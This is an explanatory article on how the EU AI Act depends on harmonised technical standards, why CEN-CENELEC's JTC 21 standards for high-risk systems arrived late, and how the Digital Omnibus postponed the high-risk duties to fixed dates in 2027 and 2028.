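# What happens to AI rules when technical standards arrive late

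## How European law relies on technical standards

The AI Act is a European Union law, in force since August 2024, that regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are either intended for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, or are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, must reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The Act gives no test methods or thresholds for these duties. Those are supposed to come from technical standards, documents in which experts set out an agreed way to build, test or describe something. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, agreed to write the standards for AI but are behind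 schedule. In July 2026, days before the first of the high-risk duties were due to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU regulates many other products in the same way, from toys to lifts, and standards have been late before. The arrangement is four decades old, and its designers considered what should happen when a standard is missing.

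### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's forerunner, tried to write detailed technical rules for each product into its laws, and every member state had to agree to them. The British trade minister Paul Channon called progress "disappointingly slow" in March 1985, as Hansard's *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W* (1985) records. Six weeks later the Council (1985), in which ministers of the member states meet, approved what it called a new approach. Laws would set only the essential requirements, the results a product must achieve, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would be voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product that followed them met the law. A manufacturer that didn't follow them would have to prove that its product met the essential requirements.

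The Council also meant the law to work without standards, though less conveniently. Legislators were to word the essential requirements precisely enough for a certification body to certify products "in the absence of standards". Manufacturers could temporarily use approved national standards, and those with no standard to follow needed an attestation from an independent body.

Article 9 of the AI Act seems to fall short of that condition of precision. It requires risk management that leaves a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard setting under the Act, explain that a standard could settle to whom the risk must be acceptable, which experts should judge it and how they should estimate it. In food safety, the answer to such a question can be a number, such as a maximum lead content. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely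 to produce anything similar, because their field is too diverse and lacks long experience with its products.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives engineering reasons why standards for AI are hard to write. A standard needs a test method that gives consistent results across independent laboratories. But many AI models produce different outputs from the same input, small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and providers keep updating their models after the test. One general standard also cannot set thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Without a standard, a certification body could in principle certify a system directly against Article 9, but two bodies might well reach opposite verdicts on the same system.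 The features of AI that make standards hard to write therefore also make the AI Act depend on them more than the designers of 1985 intended any law to.

### From request to citation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs the procedure today. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a standards body adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, for the application of an EU law. One harmonised standard being developed for the AI Act covers risk management, and its development shows where delays can occur.

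The process begins with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order, which sets a scope and a deadline. Before issuing it, the Commission consults the standards bodies, a committee of member states, and groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The standards bodies then have one month to say whether they accept. According to Pouget and colleagues, they usually do, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, citing a Commission evaluation, reports that the Commission took 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt a request in 2024.

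JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then drafts the AI standards. Its members first met in June 2021, two years before the Commission adopted its first AI request. National standards bodies send the experts, whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay, and a draft moves on only when the experts reach consensus. They prefer to build on the work of the international bodies ISO and IEC, partly because world trade rules discourage regional standards that block trade, but this does not save time. CEN and CENELEC report that in 2024 harmonised standards took 3.1 years on average to draft when they were developed in Europe and 4.4 years when they built on ISO or IEC work. European standards that did not support a law took 2.6 and 2.7 years respectively. The two organisations blame the Commission's quality checks for the longer drafting times of harmonised standards. They have an interest in that explanation,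 and the comparison cannot establish it, because the subjects on which a law needs a standard may be more disputed.

When the working group has a complete draft, the draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies publish the text, collect comments and vote. They have three months to collect comments, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. CEN's procedure gives countries' votes different weights and lets consumer, environmental and trade union organisations submit opinions. Countries often want opposite changes, so the working group has to find a compromise or reject some requests. If the draft is badly received, the group can be forced to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry. Pouget and colleagues describe another option, which is to drop the disputed material. That saves time, but the finished standard may not cover everything the Commission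 requested.

The national bodies next hold a formal vote on the revised text. If they reject it, it can go back for more drafting. Under CENELEC's rules, a committee can skip the vote if the enquiry succeeded and the committee accepted no technical changes. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a newer rule under which the central office publishes the standard if a committee does not respond within six weeks of a successful enquiry.

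Anyone can now buy the risk management standard and follow it, but it still has no legal effect. The European Commission must first assess whether it fulfils the request and matches the law. Outside consultants often do this work, but for AI the Commission decided to use its own staff, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The staff work from a checklist of criteria, for example that the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This reference is the citation, which Regulation 1025/2012 requires "without delay". In 2024 the Commission took 0.9 years on average to cite a standard, after CEN and CENELEC had taken another 0.3 years to submit the text. By 2026 the Commission had cut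 its part to 0.7 years.

The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction that withholds legal effect from part of it. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object, even after citation, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference.

The average time from request to citation was 6.1 years in 2024. CEN and CENELEC stress that they account for only about half of that time. This is true for standards developed in Europe, but for those based on international work, drafting takes 4.4 of 7.3 years, or 60 per cent, according to their own figures.

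Little in the procedure forces anyone to meet deadlines. When JTC 21 missed the first delivery date for the AI standards in April 2025, the request stayed in force and the delay had no automatic consequences. The Commission can press, advise and comment, and its officials attend JTC 21's meetings, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The regulation was still a proposal in December, when small-business groups responded in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal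 for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

### What a provider loses when there is no standard

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that if a provider follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only what is mapped there.

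Harmonised standards are voluntary, except for construction products. A legal duty therefore applies from the date set in law, known as its application date, whether or not a standard exists. Because the delay in the standards did not itself suspend any duties, the EU needed a new regulation to spare AI providers from them in August 2026.

A missing standard does, however, change what the law requires in one respect. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, standards can affect whether the provider may do this alone, which the Act calls internal control, or must involve a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to carry out such assessments.

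Suppose one company sells software that ranks job applicants, and another sells a camera system that picks out banned supporters in a football crowd. Both uses appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, with recruitment under point 4 and biometric identification under point 1. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, always requires internal control, in which the provider assesses itself, for systems under points 2 to 8. For systems under point 1, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts when standards are missing or inadequate.

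| Situation | Hiring tool | Biometric system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider applies the cited standards in full | Self-assessment, with presumption of conformity | Self-assessment or notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Provider applies only part of them | Self-assessment, with presumption for that part | Notified body |
| No standards, but provider applies common specifications | Self-assessment, with presumption of conformity | Self-assessment or notified body, as the provider prefers |
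| Neither standards nor common specifications exist | Self-assessment, no presumption | Notified body |

If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the biometric provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. The provider can normally choose its notified body. But if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale) acts as the notified body.

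The company with the hiring tool follows the same procedure with or without a standard. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, declares that the system conforms, and sells it. Without a standard, though, it lacks protection if an authority later challenges the product, and must defend its own idea of an acceptable risk. Job applicants also lose out, because no outsider examines the tool before it goes on sale in either case, and without a standard the company has no common criteria to check itself against.

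Without a standard, the biometric provider needs an outside examiner, known as a notified body, which has no standard to go by either. Bisconti and Galisai expect assessors in that position to face evidence that differs from one provider to the next and is hard to compare. If no notified body is available for biometric systems, the provider cannot lawfully launch its product, while the hiring tool goes on sale as planned. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in both standards and national conformity assessment arrangements as reasons for the Digital Omnibus.

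Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the Digital Omnibus allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

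### Four responses to a late standard

When a law starts to apply before its standards are ready, governments have four options. One is to enforce the law anyway, which is what happens if nobody acts and what the Council prepared for in 1985. People affected by the products then get protection on time, at least in law. But firms and authorities have to work from the legal text alone, and authorities in different countries may well interpret requirements as open as the AI Act's differently.

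Lawmakers can postpone the duties, as the EU did for high-risk AI. That spares firms the expense of guessing what a later standard will contain. But the people the duties would have protected go without that protection for longer, and postponement does not speed up the standards bodies' work.

The state can also write the technical details itself. In the EU this means common specifications, which carry a presumption of conformity and, as the table shows, give biometric providers back the option of self-assessment. But officials then need expertise that is largely in industry, and they give up the consensus that makes firms willing to use a standard. The European Commission cited the value of that consensus when it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI "at this stage".

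Authorities can instead accept a substitute, meaning another document or check that serves some of the standard's purposes. In 1985 the Council had national standards in mind. For AI, the candidates include international standards, guidance from the Commission and codes of practice, which are voluntary texts that companies can use to show how they comply. A substitute may be available sooner, but it may not fit the law. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. Even a substitute that fits may have less legal effect. The European Parliament and Council state in the Digital Omnibus that the Act's codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so a company that follows one still has to be ready to prove that it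 complies.

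## The late standards for high-risk AI systems

On 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, was to deliver them by April 2025. It missed that deadline and another in August 2025. By early December 2026 it had finished the standard for one of the ten subjects on the Commission's list.

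### The deadlines

Accounts of the delay disagree about the original deadline because the Commission issued two requests for the standards. The first, M/593, was issued in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. M/613 replaced it on 23 June 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August 2025. Some accounts also mention late 2026, a target that CEN and CENELEC set for themselves in October 2025.

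M/593 allowed 23 months. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, although meeting the deadline would have required JTC 21 to work on ten subjects at once, about 1.6 times as fast as the 2024 average of 3.1 years.

The Commission knew by September 2024 that the work was behind, because CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In April 2025 they announced that the work would run into 2026. Yet when the Commission adopted M/613 two months later, it set a deadline only ten weeks away. Any draft that had not yet been through its three-month public enquiry was certain to be late. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could arrive about a week before the standards were due. Perhaps the August date became unrealistic while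 the Commission was preparing the decision, which it adopted 16 months after announcing in February 2024 that it intended to revise the request.

M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. If JTC 21 finishes some of the standards after that, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace M/613 for those standards to count as harmonised.

### The ten subjects

The table lists the subjects in M/613, the article of the AI Act that each supports, and how far JTC 21 had got by early December 2026.

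| Subject | Article | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | In development; draft on bias opened for comment in October 2026 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 | In development |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | In development |
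| Robustness | 15(4) | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | In development |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286, published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. For conformity assessment, the Commission will accept a document that is not a harmonised standard.

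CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard took 3.1 years to write, counted from the May 2023 request, which matches the 2024 average. The comparison is rough because JTC 21 was already working before the request, but it suggests that this standard was late mostly because the deadline was too short. The Commission cited it three months after adoption, compared with an average of more than a year in 2024. The other nine subjects have now been in progress for three and a half years.

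Article 17 of the Act concerns how a provider organises its work, so EN 18286 deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. That scope is hard to reconcile with the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow the standard and be presumed to have its quality management in order. The presumption does not extend to the software's accuracy, its treatment of women or the acceptability of its remaining risks. Following EN 18286 alone also does not allow a provider of biometric identification to avoid a notified body, because the requirements for the system itself still have no cited standard.

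The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is one of the documents meant to support Article 10. It opened for comment in October 2026 and the comment period will last until about January 2027, so the standard will miss the late-2026 target. The Commission cited the finished version of another standard, EN 18286, nine and a half months after 1 January 2026, the date on the Slovenian standards body's version of the draft, which is reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready to cite in the second half of 2027. That would leave a few months at most before the postponed duties begin to apply in December, and a second enquiry would use up that time.

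### Why the drafts fell behind

JTC 21 began its work under M/593, a request the Commission had based on its 2021 proposal for the Act. The Council and the European Parliament then amended that proposal. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission did not update its request to match the final wording until June 2025. CEN and CENELEC therefore worked under a request based on the proposal for the whole of the original 23 months.

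This probably meant JTC 21 had to rewrite some of its work, but it doesn't explain a delay of years. The committee could read the final Act from July 2024, and the European Commission stated in M/613 that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay as they were in the 2023 list. CEN and CENELEC also received the request 14 months earlier than they would have if the Commission had waited for the law to enter into force.

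The novelty of the subject seems to matter more. The Commission said it extended the deadline because the matters were "technically complex and novel". M/613 requires the standards to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as what is "accepted as good practice in technology", excluding research that is still experimental. A committee on lifts can meet such a requirement by writing down what competent manufacturers already do, but on many points JTC 21 has had to decide what good practice in AI should be. The committee probably finished quality management first because companies have used standards for that since the 1980s.

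The accuracy requirement shows how much M/613 leaves the drafters to decide. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Providers must choose a measure of accuracy, declare the level their system reaches and validate that level reliably. The standard must ensure that the level is appropriate, and the same standard must cover systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. M/613 allows the committee to add measures for particular kinds of system "where justified", and CEN and CENELEC must in any case provide a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

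Bias is harder still, because the candidates for a measure contradict one another. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens job applications from 100 people in blue shoes and 100 in red shoes, a group that has suffered discrimination in the past. Of the blue-shoe applicants 50 are qualified, and of the red-shoe applicants 20. A designer might call the tool fair if it meets any one of these conditions:

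- It recommends the same share of each group (demographic parity).
- It finds the same share of the qualified people in each group (equal opportunity).
- It wrongly recommends the same share of the unqualified people in each group (predictive equality).
- A recommended person is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to (predictive parity).

Suppose the tool recommends 80 per cent of the qualified people and 10 per cent of the unqualified people in each group, so that it satisfies equal opportunity and predictive equality.

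| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified and recommended (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended (10%) | 5 | 8 |
| All recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool now recommends almost twice as many people in blue shoes, which violates demographic parity. Its recommendations are also less reliable for people in red shoes, which violates predictive parity. If the designer adjusts the tool to fix either problem, it will violate at least one of the other conditions. As long as the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, no realistic tool can meet all four conditions, and more testing will not settle which should be given priority in law.

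Regulators and companies already disagree in practice. Napolitano recounts that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. In France, women made up 93 per cent of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are designed to show advertisements to the people most interested in them.

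JTC 21's draft lets the provider choose the measure for each risk, but the provider must justify the choice. It must also identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and set the tolerable error before testing so that it cannot adjust the limit to suit the results. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing the effects on people in the real world.

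That is a reasonable way for a committee to reach agreement on a question it cannot answer. It is less clear whether the Commission will accept it, because its checklist has a criterion about arbitrary choices. A duty to justify the choice may satisfy that criterion, but two providers of the same kind of hiring tool could both follow the standard and still treat applicants quite differently.

The bias draft also shows why fundamental rights are an awkward subject for standards bodies. Product standards have mostly dealt with physical dangers such as fire and electric shock. Under M/613, the AI standards must also reduce risks to fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise in those rights and in data protection. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025 to the Commission's president,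 describes the resulting decisions as "broader discretionary choices" that go beyond technical ones. Engineers have no special authority to make such choices, and the lawyers and civil society groups who know about fundamental rights are often new to standards work.

JTC 21 had to settle all this by consensus, and it couldn't settle the subjects separately. M/613 requires all the standards to use common terms and together form one system covering every requirement. A dispute about the meaning of a term in the risk management draft can therefore spread to the other drafts that use it. JTC 21 has a group called the Technical Coherence Forum, where members discuss matters that affect several drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission mentioned "challenges being faced within JTC 21" and said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to remedy them, but it did not say what the challenges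 were.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft against the citation checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Fixing these problems would take more than a few weeks of editing.

The Commission says the review helped the experts by showing them the remaining gaps and clarifying what the Commission expected. But by then JTC 21 had been working on the request for 21 months, and clearer expectations would have been more useful at the start. The Commission's Joint Research Centre did not publish its brief on some of the characteristics the standards should have, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, until after the Act entered into force. Commission officials observed the work throughout, and by early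 2026 seven were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act.

The review may have saved time later. When the Commission relied on outside consultants in other fields, problems often surfaced only once a finished standard was up for citation, and the standards bodies then had to revise it. The Commission says its presence in JTC 21 lets it catch such faults early. The quick citation of EN 18286 supports that, but only weakly, because it is one standard on a familiar subject.

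No public evidence shows how many months of delay each of these causes added. The novelty of the subject probably added the most, because it also made consensus harder and left the Commission unsure how much detail to ask for. The standards were almost certain to miss the deadline they were given, though the deadline did not slow the work.

### The acceleration measures of October 2025

In October 2025, after both deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by late 2026. They handed six drafts to a small drafting group. They also allowed a standard to be published directly after a successful public enquiry, without the formal vote.

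CEN and CENELEC's choice of a small group suggests that they saw the size of the working groups as part of the problem. A few people can settle a document's structure in days, while a large group may need several meetings. Some experts objected to the measures, and the two organisations defended them.

When a small group drafts a standard, everyone else sees its main choices only after they have been made, and reopening a choice takes more effort than helping to make it. This matters most to small organisations with one or two experts. If the formal vote is omitted, a country that supported a draft at the public enquiry, on the understanding that the working group would correct a fault, can no longer vote against the text if the group doesn't correct it. However, the public enquiry and the Commission's assessment before citation both remain, and the formal vote adds little except delay for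 a draft that attracts few technical comments.

The measures have not delivered the standards on schedule. A year after their adoption, European Parliament Research still listed all the standards except quality management as under development. Without waiting to see whether the measures would work, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported the proposal the following month.

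### The complaint about secrecy and industry influence

Outsiders have little information about why the drafts are late or who shaped them. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part in the work. A code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without permission, unless official minutes record it, and JTC 21's minutes are not public.

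Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the Commission has a duty to keep the process open, since the standards will have legal effect and affect fundamental rights. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, to make consultants name the clients they represent, and to ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

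The organisation had already requested documents containing the information. In August 2025 the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. That reply looks narrow given what the Commission later told the Ombudsman. It explained that CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents on an internal platform, and that five officials from the AI Office unit and a few colleagues elsewhere can log in to JTC 21's folders there. On affiliations, the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

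The Commission had no official statistics on the balance of interests and pointed instead to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because the Commission did not say how many experts had answered. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint is also partly about consultants who don't disclose their clients, and the Commission did not say whether they had counted themselves as "independents". Even a correct headcount would not measure influence, which depends on who has the time to attend meetings and write text. CEN and CENELEC don't pay anyone for this work, so it is easier for an engineer whose company pays for that time.

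Groups representing small firms, workers and consumers do take part in writing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU partly funds this work. It gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, although those sums cover all their standards work, not only AI. These organisations still report that long procedures and the cost of taking part hold them back.

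The Commission mainly argued that industry belongs at the centre of the work because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but it does not answer the more modest demand that experts disclose whom they work for. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

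The legal argument concerned a March 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited. It maintains that the judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

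Under the Commission's interpretation, the public gains a right to see an AI standard only once it is too late to influence it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone can comment on a draft at that stage. But the draft contains only what the committee agreed on, so readers can't tell which alternatives the members rejected or who pushed for that.

Anjinho still considered the matter open after the judgment. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she acknowledged that the Commission had explained how it monitors the work and what it does to include more groups. But she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require more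 openness from the standards bodies.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent and to ensure that the standards organisations play their part (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to comply. The Commission's request M/613 already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months on how they have ensured an appropriate representation of interests. If the Commission has to extend or replace that request before it expires in February, it could add a duty to publish affiliations and minutes. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the new request, but the Commission would then have grounds to write common specifications itself.

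## The postponement of the high-risk rules

In November 2025, the duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, were due to apply in less than nine months, and no harmonised standard for them was ready. The duties for AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I were to follow in August 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have delayed both sets of duties until standards or other compliance support existed. Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but replaced that condition with two fixed dates.

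### The Commission's readiness trigger

Under the proposal, the Commission would have adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The Annex III duties would have applied six months after that decision, and the Annex I duties twelve months after it. If the Commission adopted no decision, or adopted it late, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

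| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III duties apply | Annex I duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A Commission decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date on which the rules for Annex III systems began to apply. At its pace so far, JTC 21 is unlikely to have a full set of standards by then, so if the Commission had waited for all of them, the rules would probably have applied from the backstop date.

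Under the proposal, however, the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could therefore have written guidelines, declared them adequate and started the countdown to the rules taking effect without any new standards. The proposal also attributed the delay to member states that had not yet set up their national authorities, but it did not require those authorities to be ready before the countdown began.

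The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the amendments. It called them technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. The Commission had such a choice, since within four months the Council and two parliamentary committees had all chosen a different design.

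### Why Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

The Council backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties did the same on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Both kept the Commission's backstop dates. The final regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

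The European Parliament and Council give their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles and aren't binding on their own. In recital 40 they name legal certainty and avoiding further delays as aims, and say the Commission should have standards, guidance and other support in place "in due time". They don't discuss the trigger they had rejected, but others had criticised its effect on legal certainty. The EU's data protection authorities warned that a variable deadline could undermine it, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described the start date as "a moving target" for businesses, because the Commission could have brought it forward at six months' notice.

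Industry groups disagreed about how the postponement should work. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that are now law. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted a full year between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties. The split is understandable, because a large company can prepare for a known date with its own lawyers and engineers, while a fixed date is of little help to a small company that doesn't know what to do by then.

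The two designs also give the standards bodies different incentives. Many of the experts in JTC 21 work for companies that will have to comply. Under the trigger, finishing the standards early could have brought their employers' duties forward, which would have given them a reason to work slowly, though only a mild one because of the backstop. With fixed dates, the duties apply whether or not the standards are ready, so employers are better off if the standards are finished first. But August 2026 was also a fixed date, and the standards were still late. A fixed date puts pressure on a committee only if its members expect the EU to keep to it, and the EU has already postponed this one once.

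The fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan budgets and product releases, but they do not guarantee time to prepare once standards or guidance are available. The trigger could not guarantee this either, because of the backstop. Companies that expect another postponement may also delay their preparations, and those that prepared for August 2026 have reason to regret doing so.

The Commission's position changes more than any other regulator's. Under the trigger, it would have had to decide when the law starts to bind, under pressure from companies to wait and from civil society to hurry. It no longer has to make that decision, but it also faces no legal consequence if the support is late, since recital 40 sets no date for most of that support. National governments at least know the date by which their authorities must be able to work.

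The fixed dates seem better on balance, mainly because the trigger would have let the Commission certify its own guidelines. With fixed dates, the rules cannot start protecting people earlier, even if good standards are available by the spring of 2027. Given the state of the drafts, that is probably a small loss.

### Duties that still apply

The new dates are in Article 113 of the AI Act. They apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems, set the requirements for them and list the duties of the companies that make and use them. The delay is 16 months for systems under Annex III and 12 months for those under Annex I.

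Most other parts of the Act kept their dates, as the timeline by European Parliament Research sets out:

- The bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025.
- The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025.
- Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, have applied since August 2026, with a few extra months for older systems to mark the content they generate.
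- A ban that the Digital Omnibus itself added, on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

Some duties outside the postponed sections of the Act are still in force but have little effect for now. For example, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so probably no provider has to report incidents until December 2027.

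Although described as "stopping the clock", the Digital Omnibus also changed some of the duties permanently. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or better performance normally falls outside it. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift individual AI Act requirements if the law governing the product protects people at least as well.

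### The arguments over delay

In recital 2, the European Parliament and Council say they made the amendments because the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late, and that these delays had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40, they add that keeping the August 2026 date would risk a significant increase in costs.

Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The upper figure is three times the lower one, which suggests that little is known about the costs. The Commission did not quantify how much the delay would harm the people whom these systems assess. Still, companies plausibly save money if they don't have to guess what a standard will require.

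Legal uncertainty was SMEunited's main concern, and it affects small firms most. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, also says that the largest companies are often best able to absorb compliance costs. But not all small firms wanted the law changed. When the Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025, they mostly called for guidance, tools and simpler procedures, while several business representatives asked for a new timeline. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the extension reasonable.

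The unreadiness of national authorities may be a better reason for delay than the late standards. Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards help but are voluntary, whereas the Act cannot work without authorities to enforce it, so the member states' delays matter more. This is convincing for biometric systems, which can't be sold without being assessed by a notified body while standards are missing. It is less convincing for a hiring tool, because the provider can check its data for bias without an authority in place. The argument is also awkward because the governments that were late in setting up their authorities voted in the Council on whether that lateness should postpone the law.

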